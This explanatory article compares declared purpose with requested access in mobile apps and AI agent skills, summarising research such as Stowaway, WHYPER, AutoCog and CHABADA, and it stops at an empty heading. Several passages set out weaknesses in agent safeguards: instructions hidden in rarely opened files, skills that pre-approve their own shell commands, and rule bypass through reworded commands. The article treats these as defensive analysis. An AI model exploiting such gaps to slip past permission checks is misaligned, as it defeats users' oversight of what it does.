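# Checking declared purpose against requested access in mobile apps and AI agent plugins

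## How apps and AI agent plugins ask for access

Checking declared purpose against requested access is a method in computer security and privacy research. The checker compares what an author says a piece of software does with the data and functions it asks for or can reach, and looks for access that the stated job does not explain. A common example is a torch app that asks for the user's contacts. The method is based on least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires.

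Researchers have compared declared purpose with requested access in mobile apps since the early 2010s, and more recently in plugins, the third-party extensions of AI assistants and agents. Android and iOS both require an app to request permission before it accesses protected data. Most agent plugins don't have to make such a request, which affects nearly everything a checker can do with them.

### Permissions on Android

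Every Android app runs in a sandbox, an isolated area with little access to the rest of the device. A permission is a named right to reach something outside the sandbox. *Permissions on Android*, part of Google's Android developer documentation, divides what permissions protect into restricted data, such as contacts, and restricted actions, such as recording audio. The developer lists every permission the app might need in its manifest, a file inside the app package.

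How Android grants a permission depends on its type. The system grants install-time permissions automatically when the user installs the app, and the store page lists them. Runtime permissions, which Google also calls dangerous permissions, cover things like location, contacts and the microphone, and the app must request them while it runs. A few special permissions control powerful operations such as drawing over other apps, and the user turns those on in the system settings.

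CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions* points out that Android classes INTERNET, the permission to go online, as low-risk because so many apps request it. An Android user therefore sees a prompt before an app can read the contact list, but not before it can send data over the internet.

The date of older research matters because Android has changed when users grant permissions. According to the Android Open Source Project, users of Android 5.1 and earlier granted dangerous permissions when they installed or updated an app. Android 6.0 moved that decision to the time of use.

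Take a messaging app with a button for voice messages. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* sets out what should happen when the user first presses it:

1. The app checks whether it already holds the microphone permission.
2. If not, it calls a system function that returns whether it should first show a permission rationale, the developer's explanation of why the app wants the access.
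3. If so, the app displays the rationale on a screen of its own, with a way to cancel.
4. The app makes the request, and Android displays the system's permission dialog.
5. Android passes the user's answer back to the app. After a refusal, the voice button stops working and the rest of the app should carry on.

The dialog in step 4 names the access but gives no reason for it. The developer cannot change its wording, which describes a group of related permissions and so can be broader than the actual request. Any explanation has to appear on the app's own screens or in its store description. Google recommends giving one, but the dialog can appear without it. Anyone who wants to collect these explanations from thousands of Android apps must first find them among the other text those apps display.

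### Permissions on iOS

On iOS, the developer writes a short explanation, called a purpose string, for each kind of protected data, and the system displays it in the permission request, according to Apple's *Protected resources*. Each string is stored under a fixed key in the app's property list, which plays much the same role as Android's manifest. Some keys also record how much access the app requests. For example, one key covers only adding photos to the library, while another covers access to the library itself. Calendars similarly have one key for creating events and another for reading and changing the whole calendar.

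In practice, developers cannot leave out the purpose string. iOS terminates an app that tries to add to the photo library without one, and Apple warns that an app may crash at first launch if it calls the tracking interface without one. People judge whether the string is good enough. In *Write clear purpose strings*, a talk for developers, Apple's App Review team gives "To use location" as an example that would not pass, because it does not tell the user what the app will do.

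Some services need a second declaration, called an entitlement, which is a right attached to the program. Apple's *Entitlements* explains that an app controlling lights and locks through HomeKit, Apple's home-automation system, needs both an entitlement and the user's consent. Users can later use the Settings app to withdraw access to location, contacts and other protected resources, according to Apple's *Protecting the User's Privacy*.

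Both systems use enforced permissions, meaning the operating system blocks protected access unless the user or the system has granted it, whatever the app's code attempts. The operating system does not check why the app uses that access. If a user grants microphone permission for voice messages, the app can also use it to make unrelated recordings. Most of the research on mobile apps is about this gap between the reason for granting access and how the app uses it.

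### What an agent skill contains

An AI agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the programmer Simon Willison. A tool is a program the model can call with set arguments, for instance to write a file, search the web or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

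An agent skill gives an AI agent instructions for a procedure. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a `SKILL.md` file. The file starts with a header of named fields, followed by the instructions in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

A skill's header has only two required fields, the name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The specification gives this example for a skill that handles PDFs: "Extract PDF text, fill forms, merge files. Use when handling PDFs." The description is the skill's declared purpose, but the agent also uses it to decide when the skill is relevant, so the standard advises authors to include keywords. A checker who treats the description as a plain statement of purpose should remember that the author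 also wrote it to get the skill picked.

No header field lists the data or functions that a skill needs. The closest is `compatibility`, an optional free-text note that can mention requirements such as internet access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts this field but does not act on it. Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". There are proposals to add fields for declaring credentials and permissions, but the current specification has none.

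Loading happens in stages:

- At startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, around 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
- When a task seems to match, it loads the whole of `SKILL.md`.
- It opens scripts and reference files only when the work calls for them.

A skill can therefore show a harmless description, give harmless instructions and keep something else in a file that the agent rarely opens.

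Installing a skill means copying its folder to where the agent looks for it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the skill then works inside the agent's existing session, with whatever shell, files, network connection and passwords that session already has. In the paper's account, installation adds no privileges to the session, but it gives the skill authority to direct the agent, which holds the session's privileges.

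The instructions also do not fix what the agent will do. The model chooses which tools to call as it goes, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and the surrounding conversation. Pirch and colleagues call it a common misconception that a skill lays down a precise workflow. Some parts are more rigid, though. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* documents a notation for shell commands that Claude Code runs while it prepares the skill, before the model reads it. A checker can analyse those commands as ordinary code. The prose around them is harder to analyse because its effect depends on how the model will interpret it.

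### Pre-approval is not restriction

One header field looks like a permission list. The specification defines `allowed-tools` as "A space-separated string of tools that are pre-approved to run", marks it experimental and warns that support varies between agents. Here is how it works in Claude Code, using a header adapted from Anthropic's documentation:

```yaml
name: commit
description: Stage and commit the current changes
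allowed-tools: Bash(git add *) Bash(git commit *) Bash(git status *)
```

Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. With this header, the agent can stage and commit code without asking the user. The list doesn't block other tools; Anthropic states that "every tool remains callable". If the agent tries to delete a file or fetch a web page while following the skill, the user's own settings determine whether a prompt appears. The pre-approval lapses when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation.

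An Android app cannot record audio if its manifest omits the microphone permission, so its developer has a reason to list everything the app needs and perhaps more. A skill's author can list few or no tools in `allowed-tools` and lose hardly any function, because omitting a tool leads at most to an extra prompt. Pandey and colleagues found that only about one skill in eight uses the field, and that most of those lists leave out something the skill can do.

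In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field lets a skill use the listed tools without asking for permission, but its name can be misread as a restriction. A skill that otrebu published on the marketplace skillsmp teaches that `allowed-tools` can restrict tool access, and gives the example of a "safe-reader" limited to reading and searching files. In Claude Code, writing would still be available to that skill.

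Claude Code has a field, `disallowed-tools`, that restricts which tools the agent can use while a skill is active. The field is Anthropic's own addition, and uploading a skill that contains it to Anthropic's claude.ai service fails with an error because the service accepts only the six fields of the common standard.

Pre-approval can do more than remove a prompt. Claude Code never prompts for the commands it runs while preparing a skill. Outside auto mode, it abandons the skill if its permission rules do not already allow such a command, but `allowed-tools` can supply the missing approval. So a skill on the user's own machine can contain both a command and the permission to run it, unless the user has set a rule against that command. Anthropic warns that Claude Code also applies `allowed-tools` in skills included in a code repository, even during an unattended run in a folder the user has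 not marked as trusted. Organisations can switch this off centrally.

Real limits on an agent come from outside the skill. Slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask. Claude Code's permission rules address both by allowing an action, asking the user about it or denying it, and Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces them. Rules about shell commands match the text of the command, so a rule meant to confine downloads to one website can miss the same download written another way. For a firmer boundary, the user needs an operating-system sandbox around the shell, which also covers the programs that the shell starts, according to University of Vermont guidance.

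On several paid plans, Claude Code now starts in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, so permission prompts appear less often.

### Chatbot actions and MCP servers

Besides skills, agent plugins include chatbot actions and MCP servers. A chatbot action connects an assistant to a web service. Its author describes the service's functions in a structured file, and the model decides when to call them. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. Connecting one gives the agent new tools, whereas a skill uses tools the agent already has. Both actions and MCP servers can use OAuth, the web standard under which a user signs in to a service and the service issues a token limited to named scopes, such as reading a calendar without changing it. These scopes are enforced permissions, because the service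 refuses calls outside them regardless of what the model tries to do. But OAuth is optional for both. An action can call an open service or use a key that belongs to its author, and an MCP server on the user's own computer normally runs with the rights of the user's account unless something confines it. Scopes also limit only what the plugin may do at the service, not what the model copies from the conversation into a request.

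### Who can check, and with what in view

Developers know the purpose of their software best, but they often know less about its access. Apps include libraries from other companies, and each library brings its own permission requirements, according to Android Developers. Skill authors have a different problem, because nobody can predict from a skill's instructions every tool call that a model will make.

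An app store receives the whole package before the public does. Apple's reviewers use an app as a new user would and see the same permission requests, so they can compare the purpose string with the feature they are using. They may miss behaviour that appears only later or only on the developer's servers. A skill marketplace can read every file in the skill's folder, but it cannot know which model will follow the instructions or what access that model's session will have.

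Outside researchers usually work from the published package and its description. Static analysis examines code and text without running them. It can cover all the files, but researchers have to infer what the files would do. Dynamic analysis runs the software in isolation and records what it does, but misses anything the run doesn't reach. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that writes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No skill file mentions the script, so their test runs never started it.

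Phone users get the store page, the system prompt and any rationale, usually while doing something else. Users who install a skill approve only the copy itself, but anyone can open the file and read its instructions in plain language. Later, they may see a prompt with the exact command the agent is requesting to run.

Only the running system can check access as it happens and stop it. A phone's operating system detects when an app opens the contact list. An agent's permission rules check proposed tool calls, and a sandbox beneath them controls access to files and network connections. These controls can operate without the declared purpose, so a call can satisfy every rule and still be unrelated to the job in the skill's description.

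## What makes a request for access excessive

A request for access can be excessive in several ways. An app may request access it never uses, use access its developer never mentioned, or use access its job does not call for. These cases can be distinguished using four sets, each made up of kinds of access such as location or the microphone.

- **D (declared):** the access that the author mentions or clearly implies in the declared purpose.
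- **R (requested):** the access that the software asks the platform for.
- **A (actually used):** the access that the software uses when it runs.
- **N (needed):** the access that the purpose requires.

Write R − A for everything in R that is not in A. Four such differences each describe a fault:

| Difference | Fault | What the checker must compare |
|---|---|---|
| R − A | Unused access | The permission list and the software's behaviour |
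| R − D | Unexplained access | The permission list and the author's text |
| A − D | Undeclared access | The software's behaviour and the author's text |
| A − N | Access used but not needed | The software's behaviour and a judgement about the job |

Unused access is one kind of over-request, and requesting access that the job doesn't need is another. Unexplained and undeclared access are both under-declaration.

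A check for one fault can miss the others. Suppose a messaging app used to let users share their location. The developer removed that feature but left the location permission in the manifest and the sentence about location sharing in the store description. The app no longer uses its access to location, but someone who compares only the permissions with the description will find nothing wrong, because the description still mentions location sharing.

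Now suppose the developer keeps collecting location for market research and mentions this in the description. D, R and A all match, so comparing them reveals no discrepancy. Location is in A − N, but we can identify it only by judging what messaging requires. Another developer might request the microphone for voice messages but forget to mention them in the description. That app needs and uses all the access it requests, but the microphone is missing from D.

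The differences also overlap. Anything in R − D is also in A − D if it is used, or in R − A if it isn't. Comparing permissions with a description doesn't require analyzing code, but a mismatch doesn't show which of these two faults is present. On a phone, the operating system blocks access to protected data that an app hasn't requested. A therefore falls inside R for that data, and any undeclared use of it also appears as an unexplained request.

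That shortcut fails for agent skills because their closest equivalent to R, `allowed-tools`, does not restrict the agent. If a skill's author lists and describes only file reading, the agent may still download a converter while following the instructions. R − D is then empty, but A − D contains network access.

The sets also differ in how well a checker can know them. An Android manifest lists R exactly. Researchers have to estimate A from code or test runs and interpret the author's prose to get D, and no file records N.

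### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the notation above, R should contain nothing outside N.

Unused access is a fault even if nothing ever happens with it, because an attacker who takes over an app gets everything the app is allowed to reach, including permissions its developer forgot about. But R − A is only evidence of a breach, since a feature for emergencies may need access that no test run triggers.

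Access can also be excessive because it allows more than the task requires or lasts longer than the task does. An app that saves pictures to the photo library does not need to read the library, and an app that records one voice message does not need the microphone after the recording ends. If a single permission covers both saving and reading, or both brief and continuous use, a developer may have to request more access than the app needs.

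Least privilege does not cover everything a user might object to. It does not depend on D, so a program can hold exactly the access it needs even if its developer never tells the user about that access. It also does not limit what a program does with data once it has a good reason to read them. Saltzer and Schroeder used a separate term, confinement, for letting a program read data while preventing it from releasing them. Phone permissions mostly grant access without confinement.

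### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed that later stage, when information moves from one party to another, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that people judge the gathering and spread of information by the norms of the setting. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into distinct spheres. Healthcare, education and friendship each have their own norms about who may tell what to whom.

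Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of personal information by five parameters:

- the **sender**;
- the **recipient**;
- the **subject**, the person the information is about;
- the **type of information**;
- the **transmission principle**, the condition under which the information passes.

In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) gives the example of a mortgage application. A credit bureau (sender) passes a credit report (type) about the applicant (subject) to a bank (recipient), on condition that the applicant has signed a waiver (transmission principle). Changing any one of these five elements can make an acceptable flow objectionable. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle, because people on camera can no longer see who is watching them. This is a reply to defenders of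 the cameras, who argue that any passer-by could see the same people.

Saltzer and Schroeder defined privacy as a person's ability to decide whether, when and to whom information about them is released. For Nissenbaum, the subject's consent is only one transmission principle, or condition under which information may be passed on. Others include confidentiality, sale and legal compulsion, as when a tax office demands to know someone's earnings without asking permission. She also rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or collecting as little data as possible, so in her view a patient who tells a doctor everything has lost no privacy.

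Nissenbaum presumes that an information flow that breaks an established norm is a violation, but she allows that a new practice can improve on the old one. She compares the two by their effects on the interests of the people affected, on ethical and political values such as fairness, and on the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for instance, protects patients from embarrassment. It also serves healthcare as a whole, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away.

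Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, with Nissenbaum among the authors, turned part of the theory into formal logic. Their model has agents who hold roles, such as patient or doctor, and send one another messages containing attributes of particular people. It also tracks what each agent knows. Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, a set of course slides, gives the rule for updating that knowledge. If agent p sends message m to agent q, the state of knowledge k becomes

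k′ = k ∪ ({q} × content(m))

q now knows everything in the message, and all earlier knowledge remains. A sequence of such steps is a trace, and the norms determine which traces are acceptable.

A positive norm permits a transmission if some condition holds, and a negative norm forbids it unless some condition holds. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, illustrate both with HIPAA, the US law on health information. One positive norm allows a clinic to disclose health information for treatment. One negative norm requires the clinic, with a few exceptions, to get the patient's authorisation before disclosing psychotherapy notes. A transmission complies if it satisfies at least one of the positive norms that apply and all of the negative ones.

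The conditions can involve past or future events, such as a patient's prior consent or a hospital's duty to notify someone later. Barth and colleagues therefore express them in temporal logic, and they show that several questions about compliance can be answered with standard procedures in that logic. An ordinary permission list can't express such conditions, and it doesn't record whom the information is about.

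Purpose is harder to formalise. Datta and colleagues point out that a log may record that a doctor sent a file but not why. Their auditing algorithm marks each condition as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and leaves the rest for later evidence or a human auditor.

### A hiking app under both theories

A developer might describe a free hiking app as a way to see your position on trail maps and invite friends on walks. The app requests access to location and contacts, and it uses both. It also contains an advertising library, a ready-made component from an advertising company. The app passes the user's location to the library, which sends it to the company.

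At the level of permissions, D, R and A all consist of location and contacts, so R − A, R − D and A − D are empty. The map needs location, but invitations do not need the whole contact list if the phone's contact picker can provide just the friend the walker chooses. A − N therefore contains contacts. A checker applying least privilege would approve location and flag the contacts permission for removal.

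This check misses the advertising use because it treats "location" as a single item, whatever the app does with it. A checker could split it into location for the map and location for the advertising company, and the second item would fall in both A − D and A − N. But Android and iOS grant location to the app as a whole, including its libraries, so the developer can't request permission for the map alone.

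To apply contextual integrity, the checker lists information flows instead of permissions. We assume that the app sends the developer's server the walker's position to fetch the right map, and the contacts to deliver invitations.

| Parameter | Map | Invitation | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Walker | Walker | Developer |
| Recipient | Developer | Developer | Advertising company |
| Subject | Walker | Walker's friends | Walker |
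| Type of information | Current position | Names and phone numbers | Current position |
| Transmission principle | With the walker's consent | With the walker's consent, but not the friends' | For payment, without telling the walker |

The map flow fits the setting, since people who want directions expect to reveal where they are. The advertising flow has the same subject and type of information but a different recipient and transmission principle, so it breaks the norm under which the walker shared her location. The developer could argue that advertising keeps the app free. But the company learns where the walker goes and perhaps where she lives, and walkers who distrust the app may switch location off and get lost. That last harm matters in Nissenbaum's analysis because it damages the purpose of the setting as well as the interests of one user.

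The invitation flow affects the user's friends, who never installed the app or agreed to anything. Passing on one friend's number to arrange a walk probably fits ordinary norms, but uploading everyone's number probably does not. Least privilege leads to much the same advice, but on the grounds that the app doesn't need the other numbers.

Least privilege tests whether the software needs the access, and contextual integrity tests whether each flow of personal information fits its setting. Neither test replaces the other. For example, an agent skill for formatting documents that can also delete unrelated files violates least privilege, but contextual integrity doesn't apply because no personal information moves.

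Contextual integrity also has a gap where one company uses data for a second purpose. If the hiking app's developer itself sold targeted advertising using positions already on its server, no new flow of data would occur. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to add a sixth parameter, for how data is used, and that she is increasingly persuaded. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), a field study of phone users, starts from the similar problem that a user who allows an app to use location for one feature has also allowed it to use location for later advertising.

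### When the author writes the purpose

Both D and N depend on the purpose, which the developer usually writes. Suppose the hiking app's developer changes the description to "an outdoor lifestyle service that connects walkers with friends and with brands they may like". Contacts and advertising now serve the declared purpose. A broad enough purpose expands N to cover everything in R, and D expands with it. Rewording the purpose cannot eliminate unused access, but the developer can do so by finding some use for the data.

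The fair information practice principles, on which most privacy policies rest, require a company to state its purpose and then collect only what that purpose requires. Nissenbaum (2015) calls this a vicious circle, because "the data collector, at will, may specify purpose". She quotes AT&T asking that companies be free to describe their use of data in categories as broad as "for marketing purposes". Developers of agent skills have another reason to describe a skill broadly, because they want agents to pick it.

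One reply is to base the standard on social norms outside the software. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) proposes that the norms of each social setting should limit what websites collect and with whom they share it, whatever their notices contain. In her 2015 paper, she applies this idea to apps, proposing that all developers meet a common baseline as well as norms specific to the app's social function. A fitness tracker and a taxi app would therefore treat personal information differently. On this view, rewriting the hiking app's description would not change the norms that apply to it.

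Someone still has to decide what the setting is. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), argues that companies would contest that decision. Nissenbaum has compared people who use a search engine to researchers in a library, but Google could describe them as consumers of its services, and advertisers might describe them differently again. He also predicts that data practices that survive a legal challenge will become the norms judges use to assess later cases. His argument is a forecast about courts, but an app reviewer has to make the same choice of setting in less time. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, acknowledge that more work is needed on how settings form and what determines their purposes.

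Comparing an app with similar software avoids some of that argument. A checker can estimate N from what most other trail-map apps request. One developer's inflated description then makes little difference, provided the checker does not use it to choose the comparison group. But common practice may itself be excessive. If most free hiking apps send location to advertisers, the comparison makes the practice look normal. Nissenbaum similarly objects to letting an industry define its own norms, which may be better than one company's policy, but the interests of the dominant firms can still prevail.

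A checker can also take the purpose from what the user is doing at the time. *SkillScope* (2026) applies this to agent skills, counting an action as over-privileged if it exceeds the authority the user's prompt gives or is unnecessary for the task. In the hiking app, opening the map would justify reading the location, and inviting a friend would justify reading that friend's number. No request from the walker would justify sending her location to an advertiser, however the developer described the app. But some legitimate actions don't immediately follow a request, such as recording a route while the phone is in a pocket, so the checker must decide how long an earlier instruction still counts. A store that reviews software before release has no actual user's task to check against, so it can only test the tasks it expects.

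## Comparing requested permissions with an app's code and description

The first large automated checks of Android apps compared each app's manifest with its code to find unused access (R − A). To do this, a checker has to find every call the app makes to Android's API (the functions the system offers to apps) and know which permission each function requires.

### Finding unused permissions in code

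In 2011 Android's documentation named the required permission for only 78 functions. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, used experiments to find others. They altered a copy of Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then ran automatically generated tests that called the API's functions. Their first tool used the results of some functions as inputs for others and reached 60% of the API. Many of the remaining functions needed particular inputs or had to run in a particular order, so the researchers wrote a second tool whose tests they could edit by hand, which raised coverage to 85%. To confirm that a function required a permission, they ran the test with and without the permission and looked for a call that failed only without it.

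The finished map covered 1,259 calls that check a permission and contradicted Google's documentation in six places. In one of them, the documentation named a permission that doesn't exist, and five of the 900 apps the researchers later scanned requested it.

Their checking tool, Stowaway, takes a compiled app apart, lists its API calls, looks up the permissions those calls need and compares them with the permissions requested in the manifest. When the code is ambiguous, Stowaway generally counts a permission as needed. For example, if an app opens a database that has separate permissions for reading and writing, it counts both, because it can't determine which operation the app performs. Any requested permission it doesn't count is therefore probably unused.

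Felt and colleagues downloaded 964 apps in October 2010, most of them popular free ones. They used 24 to test Stowaway, reviewed 40 by hand and scanned the other 900. Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 (35.8%) as requesting permissions they didn't need. In the hand-reviewed group, it flagged 42 permissions as unneeded, but three were needed, a false-positive rate of 7%. Two of these false positives came from apps that reached a protected function through a shell command, and the third came from an app displaying a web page that requested the phone's location.

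Most of the flagged apps had little excess. Among those whose code Stowaway could fully resolve, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege and making mistakes, and they could trace many of the mistakes:

- An app can ask the phone's own camera app to take a picture, in which case only the camera app needs the camera permission. Of the apps with an unneeded camera permission, 81% did this. Similarly, 82% of the apps with an unneeded internet permission opened a web page in the browser.
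- Android had one permission for checking the network connection and another for checking Wi-Fi. Of the apps that requested the Wi-Fi one needlessly, 71% did need the other.
- Developers copied wrong advice. The third Google result for one Wi-Fi event stated that receiving it required a permission, which it did not.
- Some requests were leftovers. Released apps still contained a permission for faking the phone's location during tests, and 8% of the flagged apps requested location permissions that Android had retired in 2008.

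Some developers may have requested extra permissions on purpose. Android at that time withheld automatic updates from an app if the new version requested more permissions, and developers could avoid this by requesting extra ones in advance. The true share of apps with unused permissions could be higher than a third, because Stowaway counts a permission as used even if the code that needs it never runs. Felt and colleagues did not measure how many cases it missed.

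A torch app that uploads the user's contacts would pass this test, because it uses the access it requests.

### Searching the description for a reason

*WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) searches the developer's store description of an app for a sentence that would explain a requested permission. If there is no such sentence, the permission belongs to R − D.

A keyword search is the simplest way to do this, and it fails in two ways. The sentence "contact me if there is a bad translation" contains the word "contact" but has nothing to do with the address book. On the other hand, one app's description told users that "you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS". That implies access to the user's contacts and never names them. WHYPER handles the yoga sentence in four steps:

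1. It splits the description into sentences. This takes some care, because developers use bullet symbols, abbreviations and decimal points freely. It also treats a name such as "Google maps" as a single unit.
2. A parser labels the grammatical relations between the words. "You" is the subject of "share", for instance, and "yoga exercise" is its object.
3. WHYPER rewrites the result as a tree in first-order logic, a notation for relations between things. Actions such as "share" become relations, and things such as "yoga exercise" and "email" become the leaves of the tree. This is how the system tells "contact" the action from "contacts" the resource.
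4. It compares the tree with a semantic graph for the permission to read contacts. The graph contains the resource itself, the actions an app can perform on it, and subordinate resources such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. No leaf of the tree mentions contacts, so WHYPER tries the subordinate resources and finds "email". It climbs the tree from there to "share". A dictionary of word relations, WordNet, rates "share" as close to "send", which the graph has as an action on email, so WHYPER marks the sentence as a reason for reading contacts.

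The researchers derived these graphs from Android's API documents. For example, the programming class for contacts has a variable called `email`, so email became a subordinate resource.

The inference in the last step doesn't always hold, since an app that uses the phone's contact picker doesn't need the contacts permission. Pandita and colleagues accept this. They use WHYPER only to establish that the description discloses something that might need the permission, and leave it to tools like Stowaway to determine whether the code does need it.

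The researchers tested WHYPER on three permissions that protect things users understand: contacts, the calendar and the microphone. At least two researchers labelled by hand each of the 9,953 sentences in the descriptions of 581 popular apps. They found 763 sentences that gave a reason for one of the permissions. In the table below, precision is the share of sentences marked by WHYPER that the researchers had also marked, and recall is the share of sentences marked by the researchers that WHYPER found.

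| Permission | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| Calendar | 83.7% | 85.1% |
| Microphone | 75.9% | 79.7% |
| All three | 82.8% | 81.5% |

False positives are the worse errors here, because they treat a permission as explained when the description doesn't explain it. WHYPER accepted "You can now turn recordings into ringtones" as a reason to use the microphone, because "turn" had a 93.3% similarity to "start" in WordNet, and an app can start a recording. It missed "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame" because no API document connects blowing with recording. When the researchers added that link and one other to the graph by hand, recall for the microphone permission rose by about seven percentage points.

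WHYPER's precision was on average 41.6 points higher than a keyword search's, and its recall was 1.2 points lower. But the search used a crude keyword list, which for contacts included "data", "name" and "number", words that appear in all sorts of descriptions. In their review *Android Security Using NLP Techniques*, Sen and Can (2021) describe ACODE, a 2015 system that picks its keywords statistically and combines them with code analysis. ACODE performed about as well as WHYPER, needed no hand-labelled sentences and could be adapted to other languages with little change. Grammatical parsing may therefore have contributed less than the comparison with keyword search suggested.

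### Learning the vocabulary from other apps

API documents use programmers' vocabulary. For example, the functions behind Android's storage permission concern only managing downloads, while a developer describing an app to the public might write "save photo". AutoCog (2014) instead learns its vocabulary from the descriptions of other apps. A patent application on Justia describes how the system works.

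AutoCog first reduces each sentence to pairs, each made of a noun phrase and a related verb, noun or possessive. "Search for a place near your location" yields (search, place) and (your, location), among others. It then goes through a large collection of apps and measures which noun phrases tend to accompany which permissions. In simplified form, the score of a phrase for a permission is

score = P(permission | phrase) ÷ P(permission) − 1

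where P(permission) is the share of all apps that request the permission, and P(permission | phrase) is the share among apps whose descriptions contain the phrase. In AutoCog's collection, 11.1% of apps requested the microphone. If 55.5% of the apps that mention "voice message" requested it, that phrase would score 4. A word like "game", which is common everywhere, should score close to 0. The full formula also measures how much more often the phrase occurs among apps with the permission, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. For exact matches they are the same number, so they differ only because AutoCog gives partial credit for phrases with similar meanings. It judges similarity by comparing how strongly each phrase relates to the articles in Wikipedia.

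AutoCog then applies a second filter to the 500 best noun phrases for each permission, to restore some context. "Map" is a good sign of a location permission, but one developer mentioned Google Maps only as an example of another app the user might have open. AutoCog therefore keeps a pair such as (display, map) only if a large enough share of the apps that use it request the permission. The threshold was between 80% and 95%, depending on the permission. The pair (blow, microphone) passed this filter, so AutoCog links the candle sentence that WHYPER missed to the microphone permission.

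The AutoCog study used 37,845 apps and compared the system's verdicts on whole descriptions with those of human readers. AutoCog reached 92.6% precision and 92.0% recall over 11 permissions. WHYPER could handle ten of these, and reached 85.5% precision and 66.5% recall on them. The difference between the two systems varies greatly by permission. The last column in this table gives the share of descriptions in which the human readers found a reason for the permission.

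| Permission | WHYPER's recall | AutoCog's recall | Descriptions that give a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to storage | 19.0% | 91.4% | 38.7% |
| See the user's accounts | 23.1% | 87.2% | 26.0% |
| Camera | 35.6% | 91.8% | 48.7% |
| Precise location | 50.8% | 93.4% | 40.7% |
| Microphone | 82.0% | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| Contacts | 82.4% | 91.7% | 56.8% |
| Calendar | 91.8% | 92.9% | 43.6% |

WHYPER nearly matches AutoCog on the calendar, where the API documents happen to use everyday words, and falls far behind on storage and accounts.

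The last column matters more to anyone who wants to use such a tool. Across all 11 permissions, the readers found no reason for the request in 56% of the cases they judged. A program that read descriptions exactly as people do would therefore flag more than half of these requests, most of which were probably not abusive. Many developers don't mention the camera or the storage card, so a flag is at least as much a sign of an incomplete description as of a problem with the app. Flags are therefore suited to giving developers feedback on their descriptions, which was one of the uses AutoCog's developers had in mind, but they are a poor basis for accusing anyone.

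AutoCog learns from the permissions developers request, so it can learn to treat excessive requests as justified. For example, it learned the pair (change, HD wallpaper) as a sign that an app needs to start whenever the phone does, though wallpaper apps may not need to.

### Comparing an app with its neighbours

*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) presents CHABADA, a system that compares apps with similar apps. It groups apps by the topics of their descriptions, then searches each group for apps whose API calls are unusual. It doesn't look for a sentence that explains a permission. Gorla and colleagues preferred API calls to permissions partly because many apps request permissions they don't use, and partly because one permission can cover several quite different calls.

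They collected popular free apps from Google Play over the winter and spring of 2013 and kept 22,521 of them. One of these, a guide to places to eat and drink called London Restaurants, illustrates the method.

CHABADA first produced 30 topics with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together. The model classed London Restaurants as 60% "navigation and travel", 20% "food and recipes" and 14% "travel". A clustering algorithm then sorted apps with similar mixtures into 32 clusters and put London Restaurants among 1,273 navigation and travel apps. Next, CHABADA used Felt and colleagues' map to list each app's calls to functions that a permission protects. Finally, a one-class classifier, which learns what is typical from ordinary examples alone, ranked the apps in each cluster by their distance from the norm.

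London Restaurants stood out because it read the list of accounts on the phone, the device's identifier and the user's phone number, which travel apps rarely do. It sent this data to an advertising service that its description did not mention. Stowaway would not have flagged those permissions, since the app was using them.

One of the researchers then examined the five most unusual apps in every cluster, 160 in all, and judged 26% to be malicious, meaning that they did something covert against the user's interests, 13% to be dubious, and 61% to be benign. Some of the benign apps stood out because they differed from the rest of their cluster in harmless ways. SoundCloud records audio, which its description explains but other apps in its cluster seldom do. A pet-training game was in a cluster of religious wallpapers. Two poker games did *not* collect sensitive data, in a cluster where advertising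 libraries had made such collection normal.

The researchers also tested CHABADA on 172 known malicious apps after training it only on apps they presumed harmless. It flagged 56% of the malicious apps and 16% of the harmless ones. Without CHABADA's clusters, the detection rate fell to 24% with all apps in a single group and 47% with Google Play's own categories. In a talk the following January, *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors*, Gorla (2015) put the detection rate at over 70%.

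Because malware is rare in a well-kept store, flagging 16% of harmless apps produces far more false alarms than detections. If one app in a hundred were malicious, CHABADA at its 2014 rates would flag 56 malicious apps and 1,584 harmless ones among 10,000 apps. It is more useful for deciding which apps a reviewer should open first, since about two in five of its top outliers deserved a closer look. Google has since used comparisons between similar apps to warn developers about their permissions, and researchers have tried the same on agent skills.

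### Matching with language models

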